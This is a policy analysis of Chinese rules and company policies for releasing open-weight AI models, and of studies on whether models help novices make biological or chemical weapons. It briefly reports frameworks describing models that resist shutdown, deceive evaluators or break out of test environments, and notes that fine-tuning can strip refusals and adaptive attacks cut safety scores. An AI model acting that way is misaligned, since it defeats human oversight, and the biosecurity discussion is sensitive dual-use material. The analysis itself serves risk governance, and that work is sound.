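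A model could easily pass a content test and still be dangerous. A well-trained model refuses to explain how to kill a city's population with a virus, but it should normally answer when the same person asks why cells in a culture keep dying, because that question looks like ordinary laboratory work. Only an uplift study, run with the model's safeguards removed, would show how much a series of such answers helps a beginner.

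*The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, Business Report's summary of a New York Times article, describes a shift in Chinese safety research from controlling what AI systems write to examining what they can do. Universities, government laboratories and companies have all increased their work on advanced models and agents. The summary's examples are independent action by AI systems and cyber risk, so the shift may not include more testing for biological or chemical weapons.

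China has no general AI law, but scholars have drafted several, and some of these drafts would place lighter duties on open source. For instance, a model law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would reduce or remove the legal liability of people who provide open-source AI free of charge. To qualify, they would have to show that they had set up a compliance system that met national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

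This condition could give developers a reason to test a model before publishing it, but its effect would depend on the national standards. If the standards continued to focus on forbidden content, a developer could qualify for lighter liability without measuring whether its model helped people make weapons, and the exemption would not have made a disaster less likely.

### The warnings of 2026

Official Chinese language about AI risk became stronger in 2026. Xi ended his July speech by calling for better measures to prevent "loss of control". Webster cites Sheehan's observation that "control" here means more than preventing an AI system from acting against its operators. Version 2.0 of the framework supports this broader reading because it applied the same idea to weapons knowledge that escapes existing controls. Xi's phrase could therefore cover a terrorist's use of a downloaded model, although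 he did not mention this.

Version 3.0 of the framework, published in September, keeps the principle of preventing loss of control that version 2.0 introduced. The new text describes models that resist being switched off, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. TC260 also called for research into common guidelines for catastrophic risks and referred to dangers to human survival.

A stronger warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very quickly, systems might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports Sheehan's judgement that no outlet of such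 authority had used stronger language on existential risk. It also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI development.

The essay describes criminals who used open-source tools to mass-produce fake content, and flaws in widely used open models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. But 青原 also wants developers to share safety tools as open source, and complains that distrust between major powers makes cooperation on open source harder. The essay does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Its examples of misuse are disinformation and automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and 青原 says such risks cross borders too easily for one country to manage alone.

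Other Chinese statements were more sceptical of catastrophic warnings. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times, reported in September that China had rejected what it saw as "fearmongering" from Silicon Valley. Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. The *Qiushi* essay shows that the Party's own press can discuss human extinction, but officials may still prioritise social stability when they write rules.

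The NDRC, China's planning agency, promised in November to speed up AI legislation. Any new laws could create binding duties to address the risks that the framework describes. They could also add rules on content and consumer protection, which Chinese regulators already know how to enforce.

### Why Beijing has tolerated open release

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Webster therefore infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He bases his explanation on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts and presents it as a set of hypotheses.

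Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to restrict open models once dissidents can use them to organise against the Party, though some observers expect it to. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor what they post, so a campaign that reached many people would probably be traceable whether or not its organisers used AI. Published Chinese models also have some political restraint trained into them. The most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which a dissident group would struggle to buy unnoticed.

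That surveillance offers much less protection against a biological weapon than against political dissent. Someone trying to grow a pathogen doesn't need to reach an audience, and could be working in another country with a smaller model. An outbreak that began there could still spread to China.

Webster considers cyberattacks a more plausible reason for a change of policy. A joint American and British assessment had rated recent Chinese models significantly behind the leading models in offensive cyber ability. Even a stronger model would change the danger to China only if it reached people who wanted to attack the country, had the skill and computers to do so, and could not succeed with existing tools. Webster expects Beijing to consider all these conditions, not just a benchmark score. This is essentially a marginal-risk argument, although he doesn't use the term.

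Chinese officials may also be more patient because China is behind the United States. Webster estimates that the best Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts told him that Americans would probably run into unexpected dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release or require specific safeguards. Raschka later estimated the gap at about three months, which would halve that time.

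This plan works better for some dangers than for others. If an American model starts breaking out of its test environment, Chinese developers can learn from the incident before their own models reach the same level. They may get no such warning about weapons assistance, because an American company's filters and account bans could prevent misuse of a closed model. The first open model with the same ability would not have those protections, so the first serious incident might involve a Chinese model. To be warned in advance, Beijing would need test results from the American model, which the United States might keep secret.

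Webster suggests that Chinese leaders might take notice and introduce new controls if someone proved that a model could help produce a new pathogen or toxic agent, ideally in a laboratory and not in an attack. In Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly said that as open models approach the cyber and biosecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States had, that they are too dangerous to release.

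China could introduce new controls without banning open-weight releases. Webster notes that Chinese regulators already oversee several stages of a model's development, from training data to the finished service. They could let publication continue on the condition that developers remove dangerous material before training or teach models to refuse certain requests. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks a major incident might lead Beijing to stop only the most advanced open releases. Cheung and Wang expect China to grade models by risk.

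Any of these middle courses would depend on good measurement. CNAS (2026) argues that an open model that passes a badly designed test will spread worldwide, and people can then adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design. According to Wang in September 2026, China still needed to develop routine professional testing of guardrails.

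## Chinese proposals and rules for tiered release

Several Chinese scholars want the state to sort AI models by sensitivity and set a different release rule for each group, an approach called tiered governance (*fenji guanli*). Developers could publish ordinary models freely but would have to keep the most sensitive ones closed. No Chinese law sets up such a system yet, but in October 2026 the Commerce Ministry drafted export rules that treat some transfers of AI technology more strictly than others. In December, DeepSeek announced its own system of levels for deciding which weights to publish.

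### Proposals from legal scholars

Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier scheme in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. As Cheung and Wang describe it, developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file information with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, though developers might open it within a limited, strictly controlled scope.

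The scheme sorts technology mainly by its importance to the state, which is a poor guide to weapons risk. A small model trained on viral genomes might look like basic research software and need only a filing, even if it would help someone develop a pathogen more than a much larger chatbot would. Regulators could put such a model in the top tier, but they would first have to test what it could do.

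Huang Li, whose research had support from a major National Social Science Fund project, proposes a negative list, under which developers could publish anything not listed. The list would bar the release of models whose weights someone could use to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, and of models whose parameters could help people find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

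Huang's criterion is clear about the danger but very broad. Read literally, it could cover any model that knows enough chemistry to suggest a route to a toxic compound, even if the route is in a textbook. Huang's list, as Cheung and Wang summarise it, has neither the US executive order's condition that the help be substantial nor NTIA's comparison with the internet and other models. Unless a regulator added a similar condition, the list could rule out most capable general-purpose models, including many that people have already downloaded.

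Some kind of grading has fairly wide support among Chinese specialists in AI law. Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law have both argued for it. By late July 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to a general audience.

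Some people in the industry doubt that the most advanced models need such treatment. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing these models' weights changes little, because most people lack the computers to run them at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has the computers, but it also has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for rival states but weaker for biological weapons, since one person seeking laboratory advice needs only a single copy of a model for a few weeks and can rent the hardware.

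### The Commerce Ministry's talks with developers

Before the ministry published any draft, it convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 cited by Cheung and Wang. Officials also suggested using the National Security Law to punish anyone who leaked or stole AI technology.

A theft offence would protect closed weights and trade secrets but not prevent misuse of weights that a company chose to publish. The talks did not stop open releases. Xi Jinping endorsed open source in Shanghai ten days after the Reuters report, and Moonshot, which was not among the three companies named, uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July.

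### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). They proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. They also ordered exporters to register transfers of those technologies while the ministries finish the catalogue.

Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Five are in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26. The ban would include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so a company could still export it with a licence.

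The registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies when a Chinese company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can name other cases. The duty also covers exports already under way on 16 October. Exporters must give details of themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal.

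Registration gives the ministry information about an export, but the announcement does not make approval a condition of exporting. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, have reportedly registered. If so, that shows that developers take the duty seriously, but not that officials have examined their models for weapons risk.

It is unclear how the duty applies to a developer that posts weights for anyone to download. An open licence authorises people abroad to use Chinese technology, which is one of the listed cases. But the form is designed for a deal with a known recipient, destination and price, none of which exist when a developer uploads weights for public download. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a technology falls within the duty, so a cautious developer might register a release that another would not.

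Public comment on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November. No final version appears to have followed by early December, so the bans, licences and exemptions are still proposals.

### Which large models the draft would cover

The draft reportedly covers large models that were trained with 10²⁶ operations, have 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. The 2023 US executive order and the AI Diffusion rule use the same compute figure, but the other two criteria considerably change which Chinese models qualify.

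A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter a model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model on 40 trillion tokens, and the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token. These figures are invented but plausible for a large model of this kind.

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

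The result is about an eighth of the 10²⁶ compute threshold. To reach the threshold with the same training data, the model would have to use more than 400 billion parameters per token. By Luong's figures, the compute threshold alone might not have covered any Chinese model in 2025. The parameter threshold would easily cover the hypothetical model if it counts all parameters.

A ranking would cover strong models that are small or efficient, but which models it covered would depend on the ranking officials used and when they checked it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was thirteenth on one leaderboard in November, outside the top ten, although the draft would still have covered it because of its size. A model in tenth place could also leave the controlled group when a competitor released a better one, without becoming any less capable.

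None of the three criteria measures how much a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Evo, an open biological design tool released in 2024, had about 7 billion parameters, or 0.35 per cent of the size threshold. A successor far better at designing viral proteins could still meet none of the criteria, because a ranking of general capability would be unlikely to include a model that only processes genetic sequences.

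### Biological and chemical risk in the draft

The ministry's spokesperson explained the reasons for the controls in published answers, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). For the AI technologies, the spokesperson cited the danger of cyberattack. Malicious code produced by AI could be used against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, the spokesperson said, and could threaten "common human security" if non-state actors obtained it. The spokesperson did not mention chemical or biological weapons.

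In the same answers, the spokesperson cited biosecurity as a reason for controlling biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of certain technologies involving pathogenic microorganisms, which the spokesperson linked directly to human health and national biosecurity. This suggests that the ministry sees biological risk mainly as laboratory methods and expertise leaving China. The ban could stop a company from selling a pathogen technique abroad. It is unclear whether it would also cover a general-purpose model that had learned a similar technique from published papers, but the exclusion for public technology suggests that it would not.

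### The automatic licence for open-sourcing

The ministry would let a developer that open-sources a restricted AI technology get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as essentially "file and export". The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or similar routes. A developer would therefore need a licence at most for the first publication, and once the weights were public, anyone could copy them abroad without one.

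This exclusion closely resembles the published exclusion in American export law, and it may make the automatic licence easy to avoid. A developer could first post its weights on a Chinese website that foreigners can reach, then upload them to Hugging Face and argue that the model was already public. The ministry could reply that the first posting was itself an export, and the final rules would have to settle the point.

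The spokesperson said the easier routes reflect "tiered and classified" management. Unlike Chen's tiers, these routes depend mostly on how a company transfers a technology.

| Transfer of a large model covered by the restrictions | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access from abroad through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls on large models |
| Lightweight deployment on a user's own device | Outside the controls on large models |
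| Installation abroad on the company's own cloud | Automatic licence may be available |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Licence required |
| Open-sourcing | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public | Excluded |

The result is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a model on one foreign bank's servers, which gives officials a chance to ask who the customer is. If it published the same weights for anyone to use, including the bank, it would get a licence on filing. Chen would have done the reverse for frontier models by requiring a security assessment before release.

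The draft makes more sense as industrial policy. A private transfer could give a foreign competitor valuable technology that Chinese firms lack, while open release keeps it available to everyone and supports the partnerships Beijing wants. The spokesperson promised further help for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country.

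An automatic licence could still affect safety indirectly. The ministry would learn from the filing that a powerful model was about to become public. Officials could then ask the developer to wait, and their earlier meetings with companies suggest they might. But they would have almost no time to act if the developer filed on the morning of the release. To use the notice well, the ministry would need to receive the form and test results before the upload.

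### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek wrote a policy for assessing biological and chemical risk before release, and published a 12-page summary, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, says the policy has been described as China's first frontier AI risk policy written specifically for open-weight distribution.

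DeepSeek's risk management policy covers four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek accepts that AI lowers the barrier for malicious people, for example by helping them design and develop weapons. In each domain, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through a controlled service. It uses the comparison to place the model in one of three levels.

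| Level | Ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, risk-reduction measures, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that documents a sufficient margin of safety |

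A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it. DeepSeek says it will not release the model if the remaining risk is too high. At L2, it also has to consider a staged release and prioritize measures that keep working after publication, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assigns levels separately in each domain and ignores a model's overall ranking. This avoids one weakness of the draft catalogue, because a model that was mediocre overall could still reach L3 for chemical and biological risk. However, chemical and biological weapons share a domain, so a model that led in biology but was poor at chemistry might look less dangerous than it would if DeepSeek graded the two subjects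 separately.

Under the policy, DeepSeek also decides separately whether to release a model's weights and whether to offer the model online. It could approve a model for its website, where it can use filters and account controls, but refuse to publish the weights. DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release in all four domains without the filters that run on its servers.

For each danger it identifies, DeepSeek records how severe and likely the harm would be, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to the risk, both on its own and cumulatively. The cumulative estimate could reveal a build-up of small risks that NTIA's marginal-risk test would miss.

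### How a relative standard moves

DeepSeek's levels have no fixed numerical limits, so a model's level depends on what other developers have released. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of biological ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new model scoring 55 would be L1, one scoring 65 would be L2, and one scoring 82 would be L3. If DeepSeek then published the model that scored 65, a later model scoring 64 would be L1, although it would have been L2 before that release.

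A good argument for this design is that publishing a model that scores 64 gives most people nothing new if they can already download one that scores 65. DeepSeek would also gain little safety by withholding a model weaker than Moonshot's latest release.

A problem arises if a developer with lower standards publishes a dangerous model. That model would become the new open-weight reference, and DeepSeek could then publish slightly weaker models at L1 without a red-line analysis, even if they could give a novice serious help. L2 and L3 are better protected because they require a red-line analysis, which assesses the danger directly. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring that analysis at every level once the best open model came near a red line.

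In its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI tested the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and compared it with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested, including biology and chemistry. Under the December policy, the model would probably have been classed as L1 in every domain.

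Yet Concordia AI also found that the model beat human baselines on selected biology benchmarks and might lower the knowledge barrier for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The lowest level can therefore include a model with abilities relevant to the concern about non-experts, although benchmark results do not establish that a beginner could complete the work.

### What the test without guardrails measures

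In Concordia AI's tests, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to get past its safety training. Adding external guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks. A hosted model can keep such guardrails in place, but a user who downloads the weights and installs no filters avoids them, so the loss of protection is greatest in biology.

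DeepSeek is right to test its models without those external filters, but a model tested this way may still refuse a request because of its training. Someone who holds the weights can cheaply undo much of that training by fine-tuning, so a test that leaves the refusals in place could underestimate what an altered copy would do. Neither 程 nor 刘 describes a requirement to remove the refusals by fine-tuning before testing.

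Under its policy, DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Assessing tendency is useful for loss of control, because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. It is less useful for weapons, where ability matters much more because a user can change the tendency.

### Who decides whether the margin is enough

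DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee must approve any open release at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*.

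All the regular members still work for the company that wants to publish the model. Under the policy, they judge whether the margin below a red line is large enough, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis for L3 models. 刘 says it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Chinese law does not appear to require DeepSeek to follow the policy or to keep the levels unchanged.

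Each release is to come with a model card confirming that the evaluation took place and listing the risks it covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for publication. Outsiders will at least be able to tell whether DeepSeek ran a biological test. Other researchers can also test the published weights and challenge the company's conclusions, but by then DeepSeek cannot recall the model.

Moonshot has made a narrower commitment. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would raise the overall limit of cyber capability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and from its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, but kept general coding skills. A developer could treat dangerous biology in the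 same way, although choosing what to remove would be harder because the material overlaps with legitimate science.

### The Shanghai framework behind the red lines

DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. This framework is separate from TC260's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI also carried out the paid evaluation of DeepSeek's model. It says that it and DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

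The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the first version of the framework to existing models. That version examines a risk through three elements: the environment where people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables harm. For an open-weight model and a biological weapon, the environment might be an unmonitored rented server, the source of the threat might be a person with violent aims and little training, and the capability might be diagnosing failed experiments. Changing any element changes the risk, so the same model could be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

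The 2025 report uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits that developers should not cross. It covers seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated this work but covered only five areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks. The update therefore provides no newer evidence on where models stand relative to the red line for those risks.

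DeepSeek combines this approach with its comparison between models. The comparison takes few resources and determines whether a model needs closer study. The red line is supposed to set a limit that stays the same when a competitor releases a new model. For that to work, DeepSeek must define the biological red line precisely enough that two groups of evaluators would reach the same answer. 程 similarly asks how anyone will quantify the margin of safety.

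### Kimi K3 under four sets of rules

Kimi K3 is a useful test case because it is a large Chinese open-weight model that governments tested before its weights were public. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes K3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The table shows how each set of rules would have treated K3's July 2026 release if it had applied at the time.

| Rules | Result for Kimi K3 | Check for chemical or biological risk |
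|---|---|---|
| US Diffusion rule of 2025, unenforced | No control once the weights are public | None |
| US framework of August 2026, as reported | Not covered; an American equivalent would be exempt | None |
| Chinese draft catalogue | Covered by size; automatic licence for open-sourcing | None required by the reported thresholds |
| DeepSeek-style test | At least L1 or L2, depending on results in each domain | Required before release |

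The Diffusion rule exempted published weights, so it would not have covered K3 after Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, whatever the model's size. K3's release could also have exempted some weaker closed models from the rule. The rule might have applied to K3 only during the 11 days between the announcement and the upload, and only if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

The August framework would have excluded K3 for being Chinese and for being open-weight. K3 would probably have failed the capability test as well. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. One of its tests measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete, working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that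 K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

The timing shows that a government can examine an open-weight model before publication if the developer first offers it as a service. But the assessment covered only cyber capability, and neither government had the power to delay the upload, even if the results had been worse.

China's draft would have covered K3, which has 800 billion more parameters than the threshold, but Moonshot could have filed for an automatic licence and published on the same schedule. K3 came out almost three months before the draft, so it counts as technology already in the public domain. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is a closer test of the new system. Moonshot released its weights in early November, after the registration duty had taken effect, and the duty did not prevent the release.

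A DeepSeek-style review would have required more work. The joint assessment suggests that K3 was below the frontier in cyber capability, which would rule out L3 in that domain. It would have been L1 or L2, depending on how it compared with the best open model available in July. Chemical and biological risk would have needed a separate test, because a model that is weak at hacking may still be good at correcting a beginner's laboratory mistakes. If K3 had matched the best open model in that domain, Moonshot would have had to test it without external filters and compare the result with a red line before uploading the weights.

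## Whether AI models help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons

Since 2023, American officials have viewed limits on open weights as a possible response to the risk that AI models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. The evidence that models give such help is mixed. Models answer written questions about virology better than most specialists, and untrained people answer these questions much better with a model's help. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices using mid-2025 models completed the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, and no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of the newer ones.

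### The stages between intent and harm

Someone who wants to use a chemical or biological weapon has to plan an attack, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent and deliver it. Failure at any stage usually ends the attempt. A language model can help most easily with planning, which largely consists of finding and combining published information. It can help less with acquisition, because suppliers and regulators can turn a customer away. Production and delivery involve physical work, which a model can only advise on.

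A large gain at one stage may therefore leave the overall chance of success low. Suppose an attempt has four steps that depend on knowledge, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and one practical step with a 5 per cent chance. The whole attempt has about a 0.3 per cent chance of success. If a model raised each knowledge step to 90 per cent but did not help with the practical one, the overall chance would rise about tenfold, to 3.3 per cent. It could not pass 5 per cent unless the practical step also became easier. With these invented numbers, it would be accurate both to call the model alarming and to call the attacker's chances poor.

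### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that models help novices much usually point to tacit knowledge. They argue that a beginner will still fail in the lab however much text a model supplies, for example because no description conveys what healthy cells look like.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Some tacit knowledge is muscle memory, some is judgement that experts could write down but seldom do, and some is spread across a team. They argue that what matters for security is how long a beginner needs to acquire each skill.

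| Skill | Time a beginner needs, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

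Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are within reach, citing the 7,500 students who each year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms, and the amateurs who work in community laboratories or at home. These groups are an imperfect comparison, since students usually have teachers and working equipment, while a person hiding a crime would have no mentor or colleagues to ask.

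Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether making a weapon requires it. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because a detailed public demonstration would itself be dangerous. If the claim is correct, inexperience would delay a determined novice by some months. If a weapon that could cause mass casualties requires the skills lower in the table, most novices would fail unless a model could replace an experienced colleague. Tests of laboratory troubleshooting are therefore more relevant to the dispute than tests of textbook knowledge.

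### What written tests have found

The earliest trials concerned planning. In RAND's January 2024 exercise, participants planned a biological attack with or without a language model, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality. OpenAI ran a similar trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials used models far weaker than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

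By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on practical virology questions. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory problems, some with images, and test-takers must select every correct statement from a list. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version of the test, while experts averaged 0.221.

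Those scores are for models working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do with AI models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each did longer tasks under just one of those conditions. The models were from mid-2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

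Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Despite the safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse.

The multiple is large partly because the starting point was so low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the rates of correct answers at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The comparison with experts may also be unfair, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. Some of the novices had experience in testing language models and writing prompts, which an ordinary beginner would lack. These weaknesses can't explain the whole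 effect, however, and models clearly help untrained people answer written biology questions.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hands-on evidence was scarce until recently. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless task, some using OpenAI's o1 and some using only the internet. There was no significant difference between the two groups, but a study of ten people could have detected only a very large effect.

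*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

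Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Both those surveyed and the organisers had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

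| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks: survey forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks: result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells: result for all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells: result for regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI seemed to help with growing cells, one of the core tasks. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner, and among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success was statistically significant. That significant result should be treated with some caution because it was one of several comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out can make randomly assigned groups less similar. But the AI group also got further through the procedures overall, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked.

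### What the null result can exclude

The researchers did not detect an effect, but the size of the effect they could have missed depends mostly on how many people succeeded, and only nine did. If two more people in the AI group had finished the core tasks, that group's success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

Hong and colleagues estimate that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the internet group's rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's 6.6 per cent is taken as exact, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6 to about 17 per cent. The trial is therefore evidence against AI multiplying the success rate by much more than two and a half, but it is consistent with AI doubling the rate or substantially lowering it through bad advice.

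The organisers designed the trial expecting far more participants to succeed. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

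Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5 per cent chance the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly describes the results as a positive trend without a statistically significant advantage.

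Because of this uncertainty, if NTIA had set its threshold at twice the success rate of people using only the internet, officials could not have determined from the best available trial whether models had crossed it.

Some conditions also made the work easier than a real attempt, and others made it harder. Participants had a stocked laboratory, so they did not have to acquire materials or set one up, and the organisers simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn that people who completed separate tasks could not necessarily carry out a whole project. But participants stopped after eight weeks, while someone intent on an attack might work for a year. They also could not study at home and had no reason to persist beyond their pay.

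### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

The most obvious explanation is that text cannot teach manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch the work being done.

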